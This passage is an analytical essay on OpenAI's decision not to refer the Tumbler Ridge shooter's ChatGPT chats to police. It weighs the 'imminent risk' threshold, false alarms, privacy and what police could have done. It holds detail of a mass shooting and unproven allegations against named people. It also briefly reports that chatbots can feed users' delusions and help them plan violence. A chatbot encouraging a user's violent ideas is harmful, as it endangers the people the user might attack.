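The allegations about who overruled the investigators have become more specific over time. In February, the Journal's sources referred only to "leaders". The lawyers who sued in April blamed the company's leadership. In September they named Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. OPB quotes the complaint of Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher at the school, whose lawyers allege that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command" and that Altman ratified it. British Columbia also blames Altman in its suit.

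Rushlow's lawyers make the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase for something that a client believes but cannot state from direct knowledge. The phrase is common early in a lawsuit, before each side has to hand over its documents, and does not mean that the claim is a guess. But the wording shows that the plaintiffs were not sure whether Lehane or somebody who worked for him made the decision. Lehane is not a defendant.

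In an emailed statement on the day of the filing, Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane was involved or that the investigators report to Lehane. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a part.

Kwon's denial deserves some weight because he is in a position to know who reports to whom, and a false statement on something so easy to check would be foolish in the middle of a lawsuit. But he is also defending his own part of the company, since the investigators and the legal department report to him. If his denial is true, the decision was made by him, by people who report to him, or by someone above him, and he did not say who. In the remarks that OPB and Claims Journal quote, he also does not directly answer the plaintiffs' allegations that the investigators recommended a referral and that Altman approved the decision not to make one.

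Kwon's statement that the investigators helped define the threshold could even help the plaintiffs. If the investigators did so and then recommended a referral, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the account clearly did not meet the threshold, because the people who knew the rule best would have disagreed. This would hurt OpenAI's case less if the investigators wrote the detailed criteria only later that summer.

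The plaintiffs' claims about motive go beyond the evidence they have made public. Claims Journal quotes their allegation that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation" or was acceptable if it protected the brand. Jay Edelson, their lead lawyer, told OPB that Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout if the matter became public. A version of this is plausible, since many people dislike the idea of a chatbot company reporting its customers to the police, and some of the reaction was hostile when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might do so. But concern for the company's image could just as easily have favoured a referral, because the damage would be far worse if OpenAI had known about a killer and not reported them. Proving the motive would require evidence from inside the company, such as a message or a witness.

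Neither side has published that kind of evidence. The plaintiffs have filed complaints, and some of their claims may come from people who have talked to the plaintiffs' lawyers or to reporters. OpenAI has offered Kwon's statement, O'Leary's letter and Altman's apology. In the part of the apology that Brumfiel quotes, Altman did not describe his own role or concede that the account had met the threshold.

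Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Brumfiel that he was unsurprised by the company's failure to contact the authorities and blamed its behaviour on "incompetence and greed". His experience makes him a useful source on how the team worked, but he was there the year before the decision and did not claim in either interview to know what happened in this case.

The best-supported account is still the Journal's, that some staff wanted to tell the police and someone more senior refused. There is much less evidence that this person was Lehane. If senior people read the chats in good faith and found no imminent risk, the wording of the threshold was a large part of the problem. If they were protecting the company's image, a better threshold would have made little difference, because they could have ignored that one too.

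### The second account

OpenAI found the second account only after the RCMP had named Van Rootselaar, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Mother Jones, citing the CBC, noted that the company had begun contacting the RCMP two days after the attack.

O'Leary did not explain how her colleagues connected the second account to the banned user. The sequence suggests that they searched for the user's name and found a matching account, or found details that the two accounts shared. Either way, the second account seems to have contained something that linked it to the user, which OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban had failed to use. O'Leary acknowledged the failure without giving a cause and promised better detection, with priority for "the highest risk offenders".

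OpenAI had good reason to expect that a banned user would come back. A threat assessment source with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people planning violence often evade bans and continue. In one recent case, the source said, a person evaded a ban, used a chatbot to write threats quickly and sent them to victims from at least ten email addresses. If Vennavally-Rao's account of the September article is right, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her earlier account, so the conversation contained the very information that the company's system was meant to detect.

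OpenAI could have caught the second account without recognising her, because the software that had flagged her violent chats in June could also have flagged the new ones. Follman has asked OpenAI whether the software did flag them and, if so, how the company responded. He told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions.

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI discovered after the attack that "the perpetrator had used a second ChatGPT account", but she did not make clear whether a reviewer had already seen some of its conversations without knowing who the user was. If the software missed those conversations, it missed material that looks, from the published excerpts, at least as alarming as what it had caught in June. If it flagged them, OpenAI's staff had another chance to apply the threshold, possibly without knowing that the company had already banned the same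 person for writing about gun violence.

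## Whether imminence is the right test, and what a lower bar would cost

OpenAI's staff could have applied the threshold correctly in June 2025 and still failed to report someone who went on to kill eight people. Critics therefore want to change the threshold, above all by dropping the word "imminent". They argue that attackers plan for weeks or months, so a company that waits until an attack is close does nothing for most of that time. They add that users seldom state their target, weapon and timing, and that the company should refer cases it is unsure about because the police can check facts it cannot see. They also argue that referring someone who would not have attacked anyone does far less harm than failing to refer someone who would.

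Much of this is right, but the claim about costs matters most and has the least evidence behind it.

One argument for requiring imminence comes from the law of self-defence. It generally lets people use force only against an attack that is about to happen, because until then they can usually leave, get help or wait for the other person to calm down. A company can reason similarly before it sends police to a user's home. Few people who write about violence ever commit any, and if the danger is weeks away, there is time to see whether it passes.

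Waiting for a threat to become imminent only helps if someone keeps watching the user. OpenAI decided not to call the police about Van Rootselaar and then banned her, so it could no longer see what she did. She later came back on an account it did not recognise. Schools face the same problem when they expel a pupil who frightens people. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) warned that punitive measures "are not preventative" and that removing a student is not always the safest option. If OpenAI had left the account open and had someone read it every few days, its insistence on imminence would be easier to defend, though Van Rootselaar would have kept a chatbot that might help her plan.

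### How long attackers plan

The US Secret Service developed threat assessment to prevent assassinations and later adapted it for schools. For the 2019 study, its researchers examined 41 attacks on US schools between 2008 and 2017. In 21 of them, the attacker had done some visible planning beyond talking about an attack, such as researching weapons or watching a target. Ten of these attackers took their first planning step within a month of the attack, seven between one and six months before, and three earlier.

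The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. In 26 of the 34 cases where the researchers could tell how long the planning lasted, it took a week or more. Getting guns and equipment was quicker, taking a week or less for more than half of the shooters whose preparations could be dated. The study left out shootings that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, so its sample was bound to consist of people who had planned, but it is still useful evidence of how long planning takes.

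Another Secret Service study, published in 2021, examined plots against schools that never became attacks. According to *Secret Service report says school shootings are preventable, with similar warning signs*, the researchers found a starting date for 21 plots, 14 of which had been under way for at least a month. One student had been considering an attack for more than two years. Mother Jones, citing CNN, described a boy in Finland who used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare before he stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025.

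So the critics are right that a company that insists on imminence will ignore many attackers during most of their planning. But this may not explain what happened in June 2025. Van Rootselaar wrote the chats on her first account about eight months before the shooting, and only three of the school attackers had begun to plan more than six months ahead. The signs that others notice that early are usually vaguer than a plan. Of the 35 school attackers whose histories the researchers could trace, 14 had behaved in worrying ways for more than a year. To catch someone eight months before an attack, OpenAI might have to drop "imminent" and also report users who are fixated on violence but have no plan, and there are far more of those users.

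The school study also gives a good reason to keep the test, because attackers tend to reveal their plans late. Of the 35 attackers, 23 announced their intentions or threatened their target in the last two weeks before the attack, 19 in the last two days and 13 in the last hour. A company that waits will often have better evidence and wrongly report fewer people.

If OpenAI reads "imminent" strictly, it may get the evidence it needs too late for a referral to help anyone. Eight of the 25 school attackers who used guns got one on the day of the attack. Mother Jones cites chat logs in which the man accused of the Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before he began firing. No human review team works that fast, and Pulitzer Center reported that OpenAI's team already cannot keep up with its queue.

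### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment professionals distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by saying they will hurt somebody, and poses one if they are moving towards violence, whether or not they have said so. Many people do only one of these. Silver and colleagues cite *Hunters and Howlers*, a 1998 work on threats against American judicial officials, which uses "hunters" for people who attack and "howlers" for people who make threats.

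Among the 63 shooters in the FBI study, 22 had threatened or confronted a target beforehand, and only three had done so in writing or electronically. The researchers thought this unsurprising, because a written threat brings police and extra security, which a person planning a shooting does not want. They warned that the absence of a direct threat "should not be falsely reassuring", and that a threat isn't conclusive evidence of danger.

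A chat with ChatGPT is not a threat in this sense, because the intended victim never sees it. It is closer to what practitioners call leakage, when someone reveals violent thoughts or intentions to a third party, intentionally or not. Leakage is more common than direct threats. In the FBI study, 35 of the 63 shooters leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18.

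Chatbots may be helping more vulnerable people turn a fixation into a plan. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she and others are seeing "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people go to a chatbot for validation and can assemble a plan of action within minutes. Friends and strangers can see social media posts and report them, but hardly anyone except the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. If the company doesn't report a threat made there, nobody else may learn of it.

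This research is a good reason for OpenAI not to wait for a declared threat, but it doesn't provide a better test. Silver and colleagues studied only people who went on to attack, and they cautioned against using the behaviours they found to predict violence. The school study shows why. All 35 attackers had behaved in a worrying way beforehand, but to judge what such behaviour means in a flagged user, a reviewer would need to know how many people behave that way and never hurt anyone. That number must be very large, and a study of only attackers can't measure it.

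Critics of OpenAI could also quote the Secret Service's advice that the "threshold for intervention should be low". The agency was writing about schools, where intervention usually means that a team of teachers, counsellors and others gathers information about a pupil and offers help. It treats bringing in the police as a separate decision with its own threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI could adjust what the chatbot wrote to a user, close the account or call the police, but it had no counsellors to provide the mild, early response that the Secret Service had in mind.

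### What users type

O'Leary conceded in her letter that users planning violence may leave out the target, means and timing. She did not say how often they do, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In 23 of the 35 cases, what the school attacker told other people gave some idea that the attack was close, so these attackers were less discreet than the critics suppose. People may be more open with a chatbot than with a classmate because a chatbot will not tell the head teacher, or they may be less open because they have heard about OpenAI's reviewers. Nine of the 41 attackers took steps to deceive people about what they were doing, for instance by telling parents that materials for explosives were for a chemistry class.

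At least one ChatGPT user described a plan to kill someone in detail. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026; roughly, "The first person locked up because AI called the police") relays the Palm Beach Post's account of a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. He told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's car park and, if she would not take him back, shooting her and then himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

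The man's chats included a target, the means, a place and a deadline. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by then, so the case can't show how staff would have applied the 2025 threshold. But under any of the published wordings, a reviewer would have found it hard to justify not referring him, unless they thought the end of the month was too far off to be imminent.

The Florida State University logs are a harder case for reviewers. The accused man had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest and what happens legally to school shooters, and had expressed suicidal thoughts. He asked about the shotgun at the end. Someone who read the whole log could identify a target, a time and a weapon, but he had asked about these without saying he would do anything. Most of the questions have innocent explanations when read individually.

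The critics' claim is therefore too broad. Some users do type the details, but a reviewer who looks for them in a single statement of intent will miss people who scatter them through weeks of conversation. Changing the threshold would help identify these people only if reviewers also had time to read that far back.

### Passing doubtful cases to people who can check

The police can look up whether a person owns guns and how often officers have been to the house, and can talk to the family. In the Goldman Sachs analyst's case, Florida detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent his former girlfriend. OpenAI could not have made that comparison because it did not have the messages.

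Robert Diab, a professor of civil liberties law at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, draws a different conclusion from the same fact. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he points out that the police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats. Threat assessment depends on a person's history, circumstances and access to weapons as well as their words, and health professionals find it difficult even with all that information. He argues that a company that has only the chats should not have the job of predicting violent crime. If the law made it responsible for reporting threats, it would protect itself by reporting anything ambiguous, and police would have to sort the real threats from the rest.

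The critics could accept nearly all of this and reply that sorting real threats from the rest is the police's job. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many chats the police would receive. A police force can investigate every doubtful chat if it receives a few dozen a year, but if it receives thousands, it will start to skim and may miss the case that a more selective company would have brought to its attention.

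Investigators with plenty of information also make mistakes. The Secret Service describes a pupil who had spoken of a "dream of killing students". His school interviewed the people around him, and an officer searched his home and found only paintball guns. The Secret Service called the school's information-gathering "thorough and appropriate", but the school rated him four on a five-point scale where one meant high risk, and he later carried out an attack. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that in "many cases" the police received a report and did not react appropriately.

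The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, published a proposal for the company to send severely concerning cases to an independent digital safety commission, staffed by threat assessment professionals, instead of directly to the police. The company would no longer decide alone whether to involve the police, and a referral would not immediately send armed officers to someone's home. Diab compares the idea with Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which ones the police should see.

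Diab thinks such a commission could reduce over-reporting, but he objects that it would still work from fragments of conversation and depend on companies scanning what their users write. His objection about scanning is hard to answer, but the one about fragments is weaker, because a commission with the power to ask police forces, schools and doctors what they know would have more evidence than the chats. It would also be the closest equivalent to the school teams that the Secret Service recommends. The drawbacks are that another set of officials would read private conversations and that their review would add some delay, which would matter a great deal in a case like the one in Florida State University's student union.

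### Counting the false alarms

Any test that catches rare attackers also flags people who would never attack, and there are so many more of them that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Almost everyone would rather have one false alarm than one school shooting, but a company setting a threshold has to weigh many false alarms against each shooting.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's software flags 10,000 users, 10 of whom would go on to attack someone. Under a strict bar, reviewers refer 8 of the 10 attackers and wrongly refer 2 per cent of the other 9,990 users. Under a loose bar, they refer an average of 9.5 attackers and wrongly refer 10 per cent of the other users.

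| Invented example: 10,000 flagged users, 10 of them attackers | Strict bar | Loose bar |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 8 | 9.5 |
| Attackers missed | 2 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Referrals made for each attacker found | about 26 | about 106 |

The loose bar misses a quarter as many attackers as the stricter one, which means it finds 1.5 more. But it also produces about 800 more false alarms, or roughly 530 for each additional attacker found.

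Whether 530 false alarms is too many depends on what the police do after each one. If an officer spends ten minutes on a database search and closes the file, 530 false alarms take about 88 hours, or a little over two weeks of one officer's work. Nearly anyone would accept that to find another person who is about to commit murder. If each false alarm instead sends armed officers to a family's front door, the 530 visits will frighten children, lead to some arrests, and perhaps leave someone hurt. The table is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide which bar is better.

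The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions. If the police prevent one in four of the attacks that OpenAI reports to them, each additional attack prevented takes about 2,100 additional false alarms. If only one of the 10,000 flagged users would attack, and the error rates stay the same, finding one more attacker takes about 5,300 additional false alarms. The loose bar is worth having when the harm of an attack, multiplied by the chance that a referral stops it, exceeds the harm of all the additional false alarms needed to find that attacker.

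Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison with real figures. The company reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, but its post did not break them down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). (The 200 in the table is not based on this figure.) Without knowing how many of those referrals led the police to a real danger, an outsider cannot tell which of the two bars is closer to the company's current practice.

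Even OpenAI may not know how many of its referrals are false alarms. When the police arrest someone who has not yet attacked anybody, they often cannot establish whether that person would have. The Goldman Sachs analyst may have been days from killing his former girlfriend, or he may never have tried. A company can count the attackers it failed to report more easily than its false alarms, because the attacks eventually appear in the news. That probably pushes it towards reporting more people, especially after a case like Tumbler Ridge.

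### What a police contact can do to the person reported

OpenAI argued for a high bar on the grounds that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. This is painful to read after eight deaths, but the policy applies to everyone OpenAI might report, most of whom are not going to kill anybody.

"Distress" may even understate the harm. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, reviewed how schools handled threats before most had threat assessment teams. Under zero-tolerance policies, many suspended or expelled pupils who made threats, which does not improve behaviour or make schools safer and can make matters worse. CNA mentions a 10-year-old whom police arrested over jokes that adults had taken for serious threats. If a teacher who knows a child can misread a joke, so can a reviewer who has only a transcript.

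Adults who are referred to police can end up in court. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Florida faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, about her violent ideas. The charge is not a conviction, and the report may have been justified, but Anthropic's decision to pass on the conversation put her at risk of a serious criminal record.

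These examples are real, but they don't show how common such outcomes are. No critic or defender of the threshold has produced figures on how often a referral from a chatbot company ends in an arrest, a hospital admission or an injury, or how often it ends in a short, harmless conversation. The outcome surely also depends on who responds. For a 17-year-old, a visit from a mental-health nurse is very different from a visit from armed officers, so the harm from a false alarm in the table above could fall a long way without any change in OpenAI's threshold. That is the best argument for the triage body that The Tyee proposed. It would reduce the harm from false alarms under a lower threshold, whereas lowering the threshold alone would leave the police to handle them as best they could.

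### Privacy and the people who stop confiding

Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might pass chats to the police, as Futurism's Al-Sibai reported. They were angry partly about the scanning itself. The Pulitzer Center's article on OpenAI's reviewers opens with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living".

Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor known for his commentary on internet policy, argued against a lower bar in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He wrote that reporting standards that are too low could expose users to "police investigations or worse" and would encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. He also doubted that the rule would apply only to chatbots. Technology companies handle text messages, emails and documents stored online, so the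 same standard would presumably come to cover "virtually all written expression".

OpenAI's software had already scanned Van Rootselaar's chats, and its staff had read them, before anyone considered a referral. A lower threshold would have exposed those chats to the police, who can do much more to her than OpenAI can, but not to any more software. Geist's worry about surveillance applies more directly to the settings that determine which chats the software flags than to the threshold for referral. But a company under pressure to report more people will also look harder for them, and its reviewers will need to read more of each user's history to decide whom to report.

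Diab is more concerned about people who use chatbots to think through difficult emotions in private. If they come to believe that anything they type could bring the police, he writes, those conversations "will inevitably change", or stop. Huxiu also raises the possibility that users who need help will censor themselves and hide the signs reviewers are looking for.

This would weaken the case for a lower bar even for someone who cares only about preventing attacks. In the invented example, OpenAI uses the loose bar to find 95 per cent of the attackers who write to ChatGPT about their plans. If the prospect of a police report made two of the 10 keep their plans to themselves, OpenAI would find 95 per cent of the remaining eight, or 7.6 on average, which is fewer than the eight it found with the strict bar. It would also still be making close to 1,000 false alarms.

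But nobody in this debate has measured how many people would stop confiding in ChatGPT, so "inevitably" is a strong word. Anger at a disclosure does not show that people changed what they typed. The Goldman Sachs analyst sent many of his messages months after OpenAI had published its policy, which evidently didn't deter him. Some of the practitioners who spoke to Mother Jones would also question whether losing a conversation is always harmful. One with psychiatric expertise, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases, said that chatbots can be very good at "the care and feeding of a delusion". Silence would harm a lonely user whom ChatGPT is steering towards a helpline, but it might be better than conversation for a user whose violent ideas ChatGPT is encouraging.

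Neither side fully shares German's views. He expects such monitoring to produce "lots of false alarms" and worries about its effect on privacy. He also thinks a company should be liable for making a product that can encourage people to do harm. On that view, OpenAI's main duty is to stop its chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, and its failure to tell the police matters less.

Geist also objects to judging OpenAI in hindsight. He accepts that, looking back, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than banning her, but he thinks people should judge the company on its processes and whether it followed them. This is fair to the reviewers, who could not know which users would kill. Silver and colleagues similarly admit that facts in their own research took on a significance after the shootings that they may not have had before. But outsiders know too little about OpenAI's process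 to judge it, as Geist himself complains. He notes that Solomon, a federal minister, needed a meeting with executives to learn how the company's safety policies worked. Geist would make companies publish their standards for reporting users and the number of reports they make each year. That would not settle where to set the bar, but it is hard to see how anyone could set it sensibly without those figures.

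### Ministers, the premier and the apology

Canadian politicians were angry with OpenAI from the start. Some blamed the threshold, others blamed the people who applied it, and a few comments fit either complaint.

The federal ministers mostly blamed OpenAI's rules. Before the meeting of 24 February, Solomon told reporters that "all options are on the table" for AI chatbots (Q107, *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). Afterwards, Geist recounts, he was disappointed that the company had not brought "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said he had told OpenAI that he expected changes and that the government would make them if the company did not do so very quickly (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Demanding new protocols makes more sense if the old ones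 were inadequate than if they were good and someone had ignored them.

Eby, the premier of British Columbia, objected to OpenAI having its own rule. In February he told the CBC that there should be a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, because only "a consistent standard across the country" would make them accountable. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued more generally that organisations whose mistakes can endanger the public should not decide for themselves what they have to report. Both objections concern who sets the threshold, not whether it should require imminence. A national standard could also require imminent risk, and reviewers would then face the same difficulty with the same chats.

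British Columbia's legal case focuses on how OpenAI applied the threshold rather than on its wording. When the province announced legal action (Government of British Columbia, 2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma spoke of OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement after threats were flagged" and of holding its decision-makers to account. The suit that followed alleges that leaders overruled the safety team. The province can consistently believe that the threshold was bad and that executives also misapplied it. But the more it blames the wording in court, the more easily those executives can reply that they followed the rule they had.

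In his letter of April 2026, Altman wrote that an apology was necessary to recognise the "harm and irreversible loss" the town had suffered, and promised to work with all levels of government to prevent anything similar. In the passages that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, he did not say that the threshold was too high or that his staff had misread the chats, and a spokesperson declined to add anything. Two months earlier, O'Leary had written that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria. She thus came close to conceding that the old criteria were at fault, though she maintained that the company had applied them properly.

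Eby made the most serious charge, which concerns the result more than the rule. He said in February that "it looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings (Depner, 2026, *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge*). He added that he was angry about it and was "trying hard not to rush to judgment". He was right to hedge, because a referral could have prevented the killings only if the police could have done something useful with it.

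## Whether a report in June 2025 could have prevented the attack

Whether a referral in June 2025 would have saved anyone depends on what the police knew, what the law let them do, and what Van Rootselaar did over the next eight months. OpenAI's staff couldn't see any of this, so the likely police response can't show whether they decided well or badly. Their decision should be judged by what they could see at the time, and not telling the police could have been wrong even if a referral would not have prevented the attack. The likely police response does matter to Eby's charge that the company could have prevented the killings, and to the lawsuits, where the families have to connect the missing referral to the deaths.

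### What the police already knew

The RCMP had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times. Global News (2026) reported that officers went to her home over her mental health and at times took her into custody for assessment. She was hospitalized more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, including for some weeks of treatment in Prince George in 2023. At some point she had also set her room on fire. The last known police visit before the shooting, over her mental health and self-harm, was in spring 2025, not long before OpenAI banned her first account.

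An RCMP constable wrote in a sworn application for search warrants that the shooter had mental health problems and was "fascinated by firearms", according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns*. The constable wrote this after the attack, so it doesn't prove that local officers had noticed the fascination by June 2025.

Police knew about guns in the house because they had once seized some. The day after the shooting, officials said the seizure happened "a couple of years ago" and the guns were returned after a successful court petition, Global News reported. Van Rootselaar's mother had a valid firearms licence. Van Rootselaar's own, a minor's licence that let her borrow guns but not own them, had expired in 2024. Lawyers who spoke to CTV News asked why guns had been returned to a home where police had apprehended a teenager under the Mental Health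 Act. Part of the answer is that owners have a legal right to apply for the return of seized guns, as Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV.

As far as the public record shows, those earlier calls concerned a young person who was a danger to herself and, because of the fire, perhaps to her household. Nothing published suggests that the police knew about the chats, which a referral would have added to their files.

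### The guns that went back

Accounts differ on when the police returned the guns. A relative told The Globe and Mail that it was roughly a month before the shooting, which would be January 2026. But in August 2024 Van Rootselaar's mother posted a photograph of rifles in a gun cabinet and wrote about taking them out for target practice (Kirkey, 2026, *Why were seized firearms returned to home of Tumbler Ridge mass shooter?*). An expert who looked at the photograph for Global News thought one of the rifles was an SKS, a Soviet-designed semi-automatic.

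The model matters because The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that the RCMP once confiscated an SKS. If that is the gun in the photograph, then by August 2024 the police had either already returned it or not yet taken it. If they had not yet taken it, the relative could still be right about January 2026.

It is also unclear whether she used a returned gun in the attack. Three days after the shooting, RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) stated that the force had never previously seized the main gun found at the school and did not know where it came from. Police had not previously seized the shotgun found at the home either. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), published on 24 November, reports a claim that the RCMP had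 returned a gun used in the attack. Both can be true if the returned gun was the second of the two that officers found at the school. Otherwise, one is wrong, and the RCMP's statement is more likely to be out of date because investigators were still tracing the guns when the force issued it. Tracing is slow in Canada, where most owners don't have to register ordinary rifles and shotguns.

### What officers could have done with a referral

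Police need no special power to visit a home and ask questions, though the family could have refused to answer or to let them in. Van Rootselaar was 17, so the obvious person to speak to was her mother, who had the gun licence. A parent who learns that her child has been writing about shooting people can move the guns to a friend's house that day without waiting for a court order.

Police would have needed more to take Van Rootselaar to hospital. Under the Mental Health Act, an officer can take someone to be examined if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer may rely on information from someone else, so a referral could have counted, but old chats are weak evidence of how a person is acting now. A doctor or nurse could then have signed a certificate to hold her for up to 48 hours, according to The Canadian Press.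 A longer stay needs a second certificate. North Shore News described a woman in Prince George whom a hospital kept for 30 days. She had told officers that people were watching her through cameras, a much clearer sign of illness than anything OpenAI is known to have had. If Van Rootselaar had been calm and told the doctor she had been writing fiction, the hospital might have released her the same day.

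The Criminal Code also lets police seize guns if they have reasonable grounds to think it unsafe for someone to have them, according to *What Do I Do If My Gun Was Seized By The Police?*, a guide by the Calgary law firm Wyman & Williamson. Police normally need a warrant but can act without one in an emergency, according to another firm, Strategic Criminal Defence. A court then decides whether the owner gets the guns back.

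Police do not always win at that stage. Law360 Canada's *Section 117.05 firearms hearing* describes the case of a woman, Dupree, whose doctor had called the police. She had passive suicidal thoughts and had stopped taking her medication because of its side effects. The judge had to decide whether it was more likely than not that there were "legitimate concerns", and found no basis for keeping her guns from her. She had no criminal record, and her husband testified that he did not think she was a threat to herself or the family. Pages of chats about shooting people would have given the police a stronger case than they had against Dupree.

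A faster route is an emergency prohibition order, which anyone can ask a court to make. The Government of Canada's *When an emergency prohibition order is made against you* explains that the order revokes a person's licence and removes their guns for up to 30 days, then the guns are returned. If a judge had made one at the end of June 2025, it would have expired by the end of July, more than six months before the attack.

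An order barring Van Rootselaar alone from having guns would have achieved little, since she had no licence and the guns in the safe were her family's. To remove those, police would have needed her mother's cooperation or a case against her mother keeping them. Under the Criminal Code, a court that bars someone from having guns can also restrict the guns of a person who lives with them. But that would have required two orders, the second against a licensed adult whom nobody had accused of planning anything.

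### What the Bryant complaint adds

The best public record of how Van Rootselaar prepared is the American case against James Bryant, the alleged co-conspirator. A grand jury in Washington state has indicted Bryant for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). An indictment means only that there is probable cause. The details come from an FBI agent's sworn complaint, which no court has tested.

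The complaint dates the pair's messages about preparing the Tumbler Ridge attack from November 2025 to the day of the killings, but some of the alleged preparation is older. In *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026), The Canadian Press quotes messages from August 2025 in which the two compared possible targets, including Walmart, Costco and a mall. Van Rootselaar wrote that she wanted to avoid a school, though there were "so many reasons why it's ideal". About six months before the attack, she allegedly told Bryant she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and was hiding them in her room to use in a mass shooting. She also said she had persuaded someone to buy ammunition for her.

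| When | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Police seize guns from the home | RCMP confirms it but has published no exact date |
| Spring 2025 | Last known police visit | Reported, with few details |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the first account | OpenAI confirms it |
| About August 2025 | Van Rootselaar discusses targets and says she has stolen the family's guns | FBI allegation |
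| November 2025 | Messages about preparing the Tumbler Ridge attack begin | FBI allegation |
| 6 January 2026 | She asks whether Bryant would report her for planning to attack her old school instead of a mall | FBI allegation |
| About January 2026 | Police return the seized guns | One relative's account, in doubt because of the 2024 photograph |

If the allegations are true, no attack was close in June, because Van Rootselaar was still comparing targets two months later and still asking about the school in January. This supports OpenAI's position on imminence, the part of the threshold that had the least evidence at the time.

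The texts that Bryant's lawyers counted begin on 1 August, so they can't show whether she intended to kill anyone in June. The complaint says that she and Bryant had fallen out of touch while she was in an institution, and that they spoke daily only in the last six months. She may already have had the idea by June. Mother Jones reported that the banned account had discussed an attack on a famous mall, and she was still writing to Bryant about malls in August and January. If the magazine is right about the first account, she had kept the same idea for about seven months.

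The threshold requires imminent risk, but the best time to step in may have been June, when no attack was close. The guns may still have been locked in the safe then. The FBI's account doesn't give the date she took them, only that she told Bryant about it around August. By the time an attack was imminent, she had guns, ammunition and a partner who had promised not to tell anyone.

### How far a referral could have gone

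Suppose OpenAI had sent the chats to the RCMP in June, and they had reached the officers who had been to the house that spring. An officer who knew about the fire, the hospital stays and the guns would have found it much harder to take the chats for fantasy than a stranger reading them in San Francisco. If police had shown the chats to the user's mother or a judge, the guns might have been put out of reach, or someone might have noticed that some were already missing. If the relative's date is right, the chats could also have been evidence against returning the seized guns.

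Van Rootselaar may not have been committed to the attack. Prosecutors allege that the day before, she told Bryant she didn't want to do it unless she knew for certain that someone would livestream it. She also needed other people's help. Someone bought ammunition for her, and Bryant allegedly had to explain how to start the car. Her plan could have failed if any of this had been missing. Even if a police visit in June had achieved nothing that day, it might have led her mother to search the bedroom in September.

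The best argument that a report would not have prevented the attack is that the authorities had already had chances to act on stronger evidence of danger than a chat log, including a fire and several hospital stays. Police had seized guns, but the owner went to court and got them back. Typed fantasies seem unlikely to have led to a lasting result when those events had not. Most of the available measures were also short, and a 48-hour hold or a 30-day order made in June would have expired long before February.

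Other cases in the province are not reassuring. For example, police in Victoria took a gun from Angus Mitchell during a Mental Health Act apprehension and returned it several weeks later. They then asked the Vancouver Police Department to review the decision and find out whether the gun was connected to later "tragic incidents" involving him.

A referral might not have reached the right officers, either. Even after the shooting, the FBI told the RCMP that OpenAI had found two accounts, on 15 February according to CJDC-TV, although OpenAI had also been in touch with the RCMP directly. In June, before any killings had made the matter urgent, the chats could have taken weeks to pass between agencies. And if the main gun from the school came from outside the household, as the RCMP's first account leaves possible, emptying the family's safe would not have removed it.

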